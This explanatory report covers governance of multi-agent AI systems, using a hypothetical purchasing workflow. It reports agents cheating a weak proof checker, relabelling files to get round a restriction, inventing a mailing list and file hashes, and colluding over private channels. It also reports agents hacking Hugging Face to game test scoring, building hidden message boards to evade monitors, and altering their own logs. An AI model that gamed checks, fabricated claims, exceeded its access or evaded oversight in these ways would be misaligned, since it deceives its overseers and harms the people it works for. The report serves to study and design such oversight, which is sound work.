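The software that checked labels had a deliberate gap. An agent could reformat or relabel the file so that its label permitted sharing, although the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations happened this way. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. All four models faced the same rule with the same gap, so the difference must come from the models, which supports the objection.

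But checking the original restriction closed the gap for every model. The agents still attempted violations in 51 runs, and the software blocked them all. In 44 of those runs, the agent then completed the task by a permitted route. Better rules therefore worked even for models more inclined to break the restriction, at least once the designer knew about the gap.

The detailed written rule did as well as the best software, and the agents given it never attempted a violation. This doesn't mean that written rules generally work as well as enforced ones. The written rule stated that relabelling a file doesn't remove its restrictions, while agents under the label-checking software weren't told this. Obeying also lost an agent only one point, since asking for approval earned 9 points and breaking the rule earned 10. In the Cournot market, obeying the written ban meant giving up the firms' most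 profitable strategy, and it was much less clear what counted as a violation. The file experiment also had only one agent making decisions in each run, so it didn't test whether agents would still follow a written rule when they encourage each other to break it.

The purchasing company should therefore enforce a rule in software wherever software can detect violations, such as a worker splitting an order to the same supplier. It has to rely on the worker's disposition for other rules, such as describing a late supplier honestly. Dispositions can change with the model, so the company would have to repeat its tests after every update. It could also use both methods for the same rule. Abdullah X didn't test the detailed written rule together with the software that checked the original restriction, but the combination should reduce attempted violations and still block those that remain.

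## Shared message boards, libraries and files

When one purchasing worker finds a way around a rule, other workers can learn it from the files they share. Useful knowledge spreads the same way. If the sourcing worker enters a new price in the supplier list, the ordering worker can read it there without being sent a message.

A shared store also reduces the number of links agents need. Five agents need ten links to keep each other informed directly, and 100 agents need 4,950, but with a shared store each agent needs only one. However, a wrong entry can reach every agent that reads the store, including agents with no other connection to the entry's author.

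### One hundred agents and a weak checker

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes the systems they shared:

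- A public board and private messages let the agents exchange ideas.
- An automated checker accepted or rejected each proof.
- A library stored every accepted proof, and all the agents could read it.
- A feedback line took reports of bugs and other concerns.

The checker looked for forbidden commands, compared the file with a template and confirmed that it compiled. It didn't fully check whether the proof established the intended statement. Once it accepted a proof, the problem was closed to everyone else. The agents' instructions banned cheating and threatened zero credit for it.

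In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem, which left the text unchanged but made the statement trivially true. The checker accepted these fakes, so the library published them. Agents looking for good proof techniques found this one, copied it into their notes and passed it on in private messages. Within 27 minutes, all 34 remaining problems counted as solved.

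The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports how the agents responded.

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Refused or hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs |

The 14% figure understates how often agents used the trick once they had noticed it. Only 38 agents noticed it, and 14 of them (37%) used it. All 38 ran on the same model but responded differently, so a test of a single agent could easily have missed one of these responses.

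The library also weakened the ban, because it was full of fake proofs that had gone unpunished. One agent that switched to cheating concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents also kept losing problems to cheats, because a fake proof took much less time than a real one.

### Complaints that nobody read

One whistleblower warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed the flaw without submitting a fake, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Several agents proposed a better checker that would compare the finished theorem with the original problem. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, notes that some of the converts also reported the flaw, so the cheats and whistleblowers weren't entirely separate groups.

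None of this stopped the cheating. The agents couldn't remove a fake, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody read the feedback line during the run. The technology site tbreak quotes the researchers calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". The researchers recommend penalties that increase with repeated violations, procedures for settling disputes, and a role for agents in setting the rules.

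These powers would need limits, because cheats could use them too. Suppose the library hides a proof once $k$ agents object to it. If $k$ is 14 or less, the 14 cheats could hide honest proofs. If $k$ is between 15 and 24, only the whistleblowers have enough votes, but at least 15 of them must find the fake before the remaining problems are gone. It would be safer to let a single objection trigger a stricter automatic check and remove the proof only if the proof fails. A false objection would then do little harm beyond wasting some computing time.

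It's unclear how much of the damage the library caused. Without the library, fewer agents would probably have learned the trick, but the agent that discovered it might have claimed many of the 34 problems alone. The whistleblowers would also have had fewer chances to see the fakes. Only matched runs without the library could separate these effects. According to The Next Web, the pattern recurred in independent runs, but this is still one case study, with one model, one type of task and a checker that was easy to fool.

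### A mailing list that never existed

The fake proofs looked sound partly because they were in a library of accepted work. A false claim can seem more credible because it has been stored, even when there is no checker to approve it. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue long projects together. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. Each had its own computer and kept its own written memory, and they shared a group chat.

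The agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and got the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

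AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an LLM-written timeline that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for the missing files. A digital fingerprint can be calculated only from a file's contents, so o3 invented these too.

Storage can hide where a claim came from. In the chat, the list was only a claim by o3. A file name with "export" and an exact number suggests that software copied real contacts from a database. An empty file with that name can look like lost data rather than evidence that the data never existed. AI Digest also says that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and record them in their memories as facts. An agent that later compared those memories would have found several records that agreed.

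Counting copies of one claim as independent evidence can make an agent far too confident. Suppose an agent initially gives the list a 10% chance of existing, and a record of it is four times as likely if the list is real than if it isn't. One such record raises the chance to 31%. Four independent records would raise it to 97%, but four copies of one claim should leave it at 31%. Panels make the same mistake when they count several agents that rely on one source as separate evidence.

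Agents don't always believe, or even notice, stored information. Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed a real image for the story to all the other agents, and they ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know why the agents believed the false list but ignored the image. The models are old, and newer ones may invent fewer lists. But an outdated price could spread through the purchasing company's files in the same way, even if no agent invented anything.

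Each entry in the supplier list should therefore name its author and link to its source, such as the original quote. An agent can then see that ten entries come from one email. A shared list is also easier to correct than private memories. In the AI Village, people corrected the claim in the chat, but it remained in the agents' memories. One correction to a shared list reaches every later reader, though not the agents that have already copied the entry into their notes.

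### What two agents do with a private channel

A private channel lets some agents coordinate without the others knowing. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use one to benefit themselves at the group's expense. In one simulation, agents represent software engineers who discuss their plans on a public channel and then each choose a task. The agents know their own skills and costs, and are supposed to maximise the group's total score.

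The researchers measured collusion in the agents' actions through regret, which is the number of points an agent missed by not making its best choice, given what the others chose. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $x_i$ its choice and $x_{-i}$ the others' choices, its regret is

$$\delta_i = \max_{x'_i} r_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of those inside. If a coalition's two members have regrets of 1 and 3 points, and the other agents average 5, its advantage is 3 points. Two agents can also do better than the others by luck, so the researchers compared each run with one on the same problem without a private channel.

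In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel, with no suggestion that they collude. A language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the score rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel may have had no effect on the agents' choices.

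Nakamura and colleagues still report collusion in the actions of 11 of the 19 models (58%), because they count any increase in advantage above zero. Chance alone would produce nine or ten such increases. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.1-mini, whose advantage rose by 2.18 points over 50 pairs of runs. But the researchers chose this model for the larger test because it had already shown a large effect, and the interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

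Even the rise in collusive messages may be partly harmless. In one published example, an agent privately claims a task that suits it and suggests to another agent that they avoid duplicates. This is ordinary coordination that could have happened in public. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the collusion score rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models. Some agents planned to collude but then made choices that didn't benefit them, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". This may reflect poor planning rather than restraint. Colluding agents running on Kimi-K2 gained little even when they chose first, and they left better tasks unclaimed. A model that planned better might have carried out the same agreement successfully.

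A monitor that reads only messages can therefore flag teamwork or a failed plan as successful collusion, while one that measures only results can miss a plan until it succeeds. A company should also watch some agents more closely than others, because coalitions in a simulated hospital network achieved their goals more reliably when they included the agent that controlled supplies. The equivalent agent in the purchasing workflow would be the manager.

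Two remedies worked in small tests. In the first, a monitor read the private messages of agents that had been told to collude and posted any secret coordination on the public board. Across 40 pairs of runs, this cut the colluding agents' advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 points. Exposure may have worked better here than in the DeepMind study because the other agents could still change their plans, whereas in that study the problem was already closed by the time a whistleblower exposed a fake.

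The second remedy addressed agents that spread false claims about a colleague's availability. Showing every agent a record that nobody could edit reduced acceptance of the claims from 8 of 40 cases to none. The file in the AI Village did not provide this protection, because an agent had created it from the claim it appeared to confirm.

### Agents that built their own board

Removing approved channels doesn't guarantee that agents stay separate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in the agents' records.

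About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal service that the others could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had used it to share ways of cheating on the test. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

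OpenAI says it intended to isolate most of its agents from each other, but let them delegate work and communicate in some training and evaluation tasks. The agents may therefore have learned there that contacting other agents helps, and then contacted them where OpenAI didn't allow it.

OpenAI agents turned a little-used German wiki into a message board, although OpenAI had intended them only to read the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months and shared advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that independent researchers have since found more sites where agents gathered.

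These incidents show that agents without an approved channel may build one, but not that an approved channel would have prevented it. The agents were trying to cheat, so they might have wanted a hidden board even if OpenAI had given them an open one. OpenAI also hadn't fully isolated them, since they could all reach the same service. Stricter isolation might have stopped them from communicating, but they would then have needed another way to get the software the service provided.

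### Open channels or isolation

The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents communication channels that are attractive to use and that people can monitor. The Indian Express quotes their argument that denying agents legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They also point out that the channels that spread the exploit let other agents discover and report it, while agents using hidden channels in other incidents showed little dissent.

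That contrast is only weak evidence, because the incidents involved different models, training and tasks, any of which could explain why fewer agents objected. The DeepMind agents also used their approved channels to spread the exploit. A fair test would give the same agents the same tempting task with an open board, a private board and no board, and count how often they cheat and how often they report cheating.

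Isolation has a clear advantage when one discovery is enough to lead many agents to cheat. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding an exploit and would use it if it did. If they are isolated, one agent cheats on average. If they share a library, the chance that at least one finds the exploit is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If one discovery then leads to 14 cheats, as it did in the DeepMind study, the average is about nine. But a single warning can spread just as widely through a shared library, and isolated agents can't catch each other cheating, so the operator has to find every cheat without their help.

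People also have to act on what an open channel reveals. OpenAI had a warning about an improvised message board on 27 June, ten days before the period that Greenblatt and his colleagues studied began. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced suspicious activity to the board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Unlike the DeepMind agents' reports, this alert had been read.

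The amount of text also makes human review difficult. A person who spent one minute on each edit would need 250 hours to read 15,000 wiki edits. A company would need a language model to select the messages worth reading, and that model might miss the same problems the agents miss.

Monitoring is also easier on a system the company owns. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs from agents that meet on a platform shared by several organisations or on the open internet. The purchasing company can close its own message board. It can stop its agents from posting on a supplier's website, but it can't delete what they have already posted or control what other agents do with it.

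The best choice therefore depends on what the agents need from each other. The company's verifiers can judge an order separately, so they should stay isolated until each gives a first verdict. Its workers need each other's results, so they should share a board that an employee can read. The company could turn off their private messages, since groups in the Hierarchical Game cooperated just as well with public messages alone. If any agent reports a problem, software should pause the affected order until an employee reviews it. This could stop a bad order before the company pays, though a false report would delay one order.

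## Decisions that cannot be traced or reviewed

An employee who reviews a bad order has to find out which agent or step caused it and who is responsible for it, a task called attribution. This is harder with five agents than with one, because each agent has only part of the information about what happened.

### One late delivery and five agents

Suppose the forty monitors arrive on the 4th, three days after the office opened. The agents took these steps:

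1. The orchestrator asked for quotes with delivery before the 1st.
2. The sourcing worker read a supplier's quote and reported "delivery on the 28th".
3. The ordering worker chose this quote because it was the cheapest.
4. The manager saw a long queue and told the verifier to check only order forms, without opening the quotes.
5. The verifier saw that the 28th comes before the 1st and accepted the order.

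Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which attribution can fail, and a late order can illustrate each of them.

The record may be incomplete. If the company logs only what its agents send, the log contains "delivery on the 28th" but not the supplier's quote, so a reviewer can't tell whether the supplier broke a promise or the sourcing worker misread the quote. Incomplete records are common in research data too. Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that started the study of failure attribution in multi-agent systems, contains 184 failed runs but records only the agents' outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures from such logs.

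Even a complete record may leave the decisive step unclear. Suppose the company finds the quote, which promises to dispatch the monitors on the 28th, not to deliver them. The sourcing worker made the first mistake, but the company had added a verifier to catch such mistakes. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a mistake isn't decisive if a later agent has the job of correcting it, so the verifier would be to blame. But the manager had told the verifier not to open the quotes, so one could also blame the manager. Chen and colleagues asked experts to label failures independently, with the full record and plenty of time. The experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 would be perfect.

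Finally, there may be no decisive step. Suppose nobody misreads anything, and the chosen supplier can deliver with two days to spare. The sourcing worker waits a day for another quote. The orchestrator holds the order for a day to combine it with another for a discount. The verifier takes a day to check it, and the manager releases it a day later, when a new budget period begins. Each delay is reasonable, but together they make the monitors two days late. Removing any one delay would still leave the monitors a day late. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that only the agents as a group can be said to have caused the outcome.

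The counterfactual test for introduced failures still works here. Without the orchestrator, verifier and manager, the sourcing worker's one-day delay would have been the only one, and the monitors would have arrived on time. The governance layers together therefore introduced the failure, although no single agent in them did.

### Who answers for the agent

Once the company knows that the sourcing worker misread the quote, it still has to find the responsible principal. It can't dismiss the worker or sue it. Reid and colleagues list three ways in which the link from agent to principal can break:

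- Several principals share one account. If the sales and IT departments both place orders through an account called "purchasing", the log doesn't show which department an order was for.
- One agent serves several principals, and the log doesn't record whose task it was doing.
- The company's identity records don't connect the agent to an owner.

Unauthorised delegation makes this harder, because the agent that acted may have been carrying out a request from an agent with no right to make it.

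The remedies are mostly ordinary record-keeping. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identity and a named owner. They also recommend managing agents through the company's existing identity and access system instead of through temporary accounts or an employee's login. Their sources for this include Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which they list as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, goes further on logging by requiring a record of the full chain of actions.

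A company can also decide in advance who is responsible for an outcome. If one employee is responsible for all equipment orders, that employee has to deal with the late monitors even if no single step caused the delay. This is reasonable only if the employee can stop the agents and change their instructions, because otherwise the company has someone to blame but no better control over the agents.

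### How often a model finds the faulty step

Reading a long log takes time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites the original Who&When results, in which models found the exact step responsible in 25.5% of failures in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. Later attempts did better but were still far from reliable. The Who&When figures in this table come from *DeFA* (2026), and the others come from Chen and colleagues, who collected 220 new failures from three agent systems.

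| Failures | What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Record read one step at a time | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system helped much more than adding reruns, so the purchasing company would probably do better to start by saving the quotes the agents read than by building a copy of the system for experiments. Requiring the exact step may also be too strict. On Who&When, about 60% of the models' answers were within three steps of the correct step, which would at least give an employee a place to start reading.

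Finding the step at fault is not trivial even with a single agent. Reid and colleagues call attribution trivial in that case, which is true only of identifying the agent. Chen and colleagues tested SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software, and two multi-agent systems. The model found the right step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, and in 30.6% and 30.8% of failures in the multi-agent systems. The systems did different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that extra agents make the step harder to find. With more than one agent, though, someone must also work out which agent was at fault.

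The models in these tests are old, and scores on some newer benchmarks are much higher. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays successful runs up to a certain point and then injects an error, producing 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out *Who&When Pro*'s single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

A model can score highly without understanding the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent called ALFAgent plays a text game. A simple word-counting program that scored each step separately found every error. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, a side effect of how the error was injected. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error.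 Models not trained on these runs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored only 56–59% but lost at most 9 points.

Failures that agents produce by themselves don't have such obvious marks. In another benchmark Xu and Gao tested, the word-counting approach found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, respectively. A model trained on injected errors could therefore get excellent test results but explain a company's real failures poorly.

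The scoring can also reward blaming every agent, even though that doesn't help an employee decide which one to fix. In a third benchmark, the task was to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Under a score that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 got 50.0% and a program that named every agent got 49.2%. When the answer had to match exactly, GPT-4.1 got 20.7% and the program got 1.5%.

All these benchmarks also need an agreed answer, which the late delivery doesn't have. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this by collecting several experts' perspectives on each failure, which treats disagreement as a property of the failure rather than one expert's error.

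### Finding a repair instead of a culprit

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid the need for an agreed answer by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a better action for it. Software restores the situation just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times, since the agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway. The score is

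$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}.$$

If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the correction and once without it, the score is 60 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis applied this to 62 failures in a simulated online shop, where single agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 recent models, with 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically clear. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Some of those may have needed more than one correction, as the four one-day delays do.

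In the order with the misread quote, the late delivery would have been prevented by correcting the sourcing worker's date or by having the verifier reject the order in time to choose another supplier. Replay therefore gives the company two possible fixes but can't settle who is to blame. It also requires software to restore the conditions of the original run exactly. The purchasing company can restore its own files, but it would have to simulate the supplier.

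Explaining a failure afterwards is also a different skill from preventing it. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it became irreversible, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures but the worst of the five at preventing them, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was one of the two best at prevention. A model explaining a failure knows there is a mistake to find, while a live supervisor also has to leave good runs alone. The purchasing company therefore shouldn't choose its verifier by how well it explains past mistakes.

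### Ten reviewers who never take a break

People can examine a few bad orders by hand, but not the daily work of a large group of agents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 20 actions an hour. Software sends 1% of these actions to a person, who spends three minutes on each. That makes 200 reviews, or 600 minutes of work, every hour, so the company needs ten reviewers working without breaks.

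Ten reviewers would not be enough, because their queue would keep growing like the overloaded manager's. The company would need 13 to keep each one busy about 80% of the time. If the agents also work nights and weekends, keeping 13 reviewers on duty would take about 55 full-time employees. A single reviewer would have 18 seconds for each action.

The reviewers also have little reason to look closely. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 actions each hour are harmful, and the software sends 18 of them for review along with 182 harmless ones. A reviewer who approves all 200 unread makes the right decision 91% of the time. The agents that approved each other's work without the log had similarly little reason to look closely.

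Reid and colleagues describe two well-studied ways people's attention fails under these conditions. Automation bias means people trust an automated result so much that they stop forming their own view of the task. Decision fatigue means repeated requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues don't give rates for either effect among people who supervise AI agents, so it isn't clear how many bad actions get through because of them.

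Human review is also only the last of several stages that can fail to stop a harmful action. The Indian Express reports that METR's researchers described a monitor that checks each action before an agent takes it. A harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or reach a person who wrongly clears it. If each of these four stages works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system stops only 81% of harmful actions. Human review failed at OpenAI when staff read the warning about their agents' message board and let the evaluation continue.

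A company can measure its reviewers' attention by adding orders with known faults to the queue. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many faults reviewers catch under their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When reviewers reach it, the software slows down or pauses less important agents. Some orders will then arrive late, but an approval will be better evidence that a reviewer checked the order properly.

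### Duties without a named owner

AI companies face the same problem with the coding agents they use internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three safety engineering methods to a generic AI developer. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, reconstructed the developer's oversight from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws.

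In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they limit the work for human reviewers. OpenAI reported that an AI monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and led to around 1,000 moderately serious escalations in five months, or about 46 a week. Anthropic described two stages of automatic filtering that left people with about thirty summaries a week, which one person could read in an hour and a half at three minutes each. The main danger then shifts from overload to problems the filters miss, which people cannot catch because they see only what the filters select.

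Both companies also described monitoring that reviewed an agent's session after it had ended, and OpenAI gave a delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in that time, and its code may already be in use. Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways an order to stop an agent can come too late. The warning may reach the responsible person late, or that person may get it in time but have to follow a slow internal procedure.

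Carlucci and colleagues found four duties that the public documents mention without naming a person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

A named executive can approve a model for internal use before its full audit, but the documents name nobody with the power to reduce its use. The companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but outsiders can't check who holds them, even for the risk assessments and summaries that California law requires.

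Oversight could also weaken even if no part of it breaks. Employees grant exceptions, delete alerts that never found a real problem and review more code in the same time. Each change makes sense, but employees make all of them under the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards may loosen at once. A model upgrade can also create a sudden gap in oversight, because monitors tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

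An agent's explanation of its work may also weaken the review. A coding agent submits its changes with an explanation, which the reviewer usually reads before or alongside the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the reviewer then checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently, and they expect this to affect even careful reviewers with enough time. The idea is plausible, but they had no data from inside the companies and present it as a hypothesis. A company could test it by planting faults in some changes and showing the explanation to only half of the reviewers. In the meantime, the purchasing company's verifier could judge an order before reading the ordering worker's reasons.

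Agents that benefit from passing a monitor may also learn to communicate in ways it can't read. Some agents interfere with the record itself. About one in five of those involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter their own activity records, according to The Indian Express.

### When the other half of the chain belongs to someone else

All five purchasing agents belong to one company, which can log, stop and change any of them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents are certain to share. The table applies these tiers to a late order.

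| Tier | Logs | Authority | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The company can record every step | The company can stop every agent | The company corrects its own system |
| Federation: several organisations under agreed rules | Each organisation records its own side | Each organisation stops its own agents, and the agreement binds them all | Cooperation, a contractual dispute or a court |
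| Open environment: no common authority | The other side may keep no log, or refuse to share it | Nobody can stop all the agents | The company may not know whom to hold responsible |

A company can move to another tier without changing anything itself. If a supplier replaces its sales staff with an agent, the purchasing workflow gains a sixth agent, which the company doesn't control. Suppose the supplier's agent enters the dispatch date in a form field called "date", and the company's agents read it as the arrival date. Each company's log shows its own agents working correctly, so only someone who can compare both logs can see the mistake. Chetan Arora, a researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that good tools for monitoring an interaction across two organisations don't exist yet.

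Under a federation, a contract could define the field and require both sides to keep records under the same order number and hand them over in a dispute. But the company's full log might reveal the highest price it was willing to pay, which the supplier could use in the next negotiation. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which Swift, the payment network, and 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Sharing patterns wouldn't settle a dispute about one order, which depends on the details. A neutral third party could settle it by reading both logs without showing either side the other's.

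A contract also can't provide recourse as quickly as the agents act. Once an order binds both companies, the buyer can't cancel it on its own, and negotiations or court cases take weeks or years.

In an open environment, even a wealthy developer can struggle to reconstruct what its own agents did. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to help review 50 petabytes of data about recent incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations that its agents may have acted on their systems without permission. Any organisation that hadn't noticed the activity depended on OpenAI to find and report it. Few companies could afford such a search, and the operator of an anonymous agent might not admit to running it.

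The purchasing company can't fix this with better logs of its own agents, but it can limit its losses from a mistake by paying unknown suppliers only after delivery. It then won't lose €12,000 on monitors that never arrive, even if nobody finds out which agent was at fault.

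## Testing whether a layer prevents more failures than it causes

Paying on delivery has almost no drawbacks for the purchasing company, but most governance layers take time and computing power and cause some failures of their own. The company therefore has to find out whether each layer prevents more harm than it causes.

### Failures prevented and failures added

Suppose a share $p$ of orders fail without a verifier. The verifier stops a share $c$ of those failures but introduces new ones in a share $q$ of all orders. The failure rate is then

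$$p(1-c) + q.$$

With $p$ = 10%, $c$ = 60% and $q$ = 4%, the verifier cuts the failure rate from 10% to 8%. It lowers the rate as long as $q$ is less than $pc$, which is 6% here.

But some failures cost more than others. Suppose the ordinary failures are small overcharges that cost 1 unit each, while the failures the verifier introduces leave the office without monitors and cost 3 units each. Without the verifier, the company loses an average of 10 units per 100 orders. With it, fewer orders fail, but the average loss rises to 16 units: 4 from the remaining ordinary failures and 12 from the four the verifier introduces. To avoid increasing the company's losses, the verifier could introduce failures in at most 2% of orders.

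A layer can also become harmful without changing at all. If better workers bring $p$ down to 5%, the same verifier stops three failures per 100 orders and adds four, so the failure rate rises to 6%. (A better model might also make a better verifier, which would raise $c$ or lower $q$.)

The company can decide whether to keep the verifier by comparing the overall failure rates, but the comparison doesn't show how to improve it. A verifier with $c$ = 20% and $q$ = 0 would also lower the failure rate from 10% to 8%. That verifier needs to catch more bad orders, while the one in the example needs to stop blocking good ones.

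### One model in five structures

Researchers can isolate the effect of coordination by keeping the model and tools fixed and changing only how the agents work together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* does this with forecasts. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the probability of each of 100 yes-or-no events from the betting site Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. The agents could all see past market prices but could not search the web.

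The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Structure | How it works | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | Three agents answer alone, and software averages the answers | 0.159 | $0.10 |
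| Orchestrator | A planner delegates to three specialists and combines their work | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents read each other's answers and revise their own | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree or run out of rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

No structure beat the market price, which scored 0.152. The comparison between the ensemble and the consensus structure is the closest to a removal test, since both use three agents and cost the same. Requiring agreement made the forecasts worse. In one case, an actress received an award nomination after the consensus agents had converged on a 35% probability that she would, while the other four structures had given probabilities of 83% to 87%.

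This fits the other evidence on false consensus, but it is weak by itself. None of the ten pairwise differences between structures is clear after correcting for the number of comparisons, and confirming that consensus does worse would take about 500 questions. The cost differences are much clearer, with the orchestrator costing three times as much as the ensemble for no measurable gain. The study also has no single-agent condition, so it does not test whether having a layer is better than having none.

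### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. All had the same tools and prompts and roughly the same computing budget. The table shows averages over all 260 combinations. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

| Structure | Task success | Extra turns | Failures relative to one agent |
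|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 263% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 285% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator and workers that also message each other | 45.2% | 515% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4. These figures, based on the agents' records, are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that 17 times as many tasks fail.

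Whether the orchestrator helps depends on what it is compared with. Independent agents, whose answers the system joins together, fail 63% of tasks. Adding an orchestrator lowers this to 54%, but a single agent fails 53%. On average, then, the orchestrator offsets most of the failures caused by splitting up the work. If the purchasing company tested its system only by removing the orchestrator, it might conclude that the orchestrator was valuable and never discover that one agent could do the job about as well.

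The study also counted types of error, which gives a rough idea of $c$ and $q$. With an orchestrator, agents overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 16–25%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, appeared in 1.8% of cases, rising to 12.4% when workers could also message each other. These counts suggest that the orchestrator should have prevented more failures than it caused. It didn't, probably because the team took almost four times as many turns on the same budget, which left less for the task itself. Failures caused by that shortage also count toward $q$.

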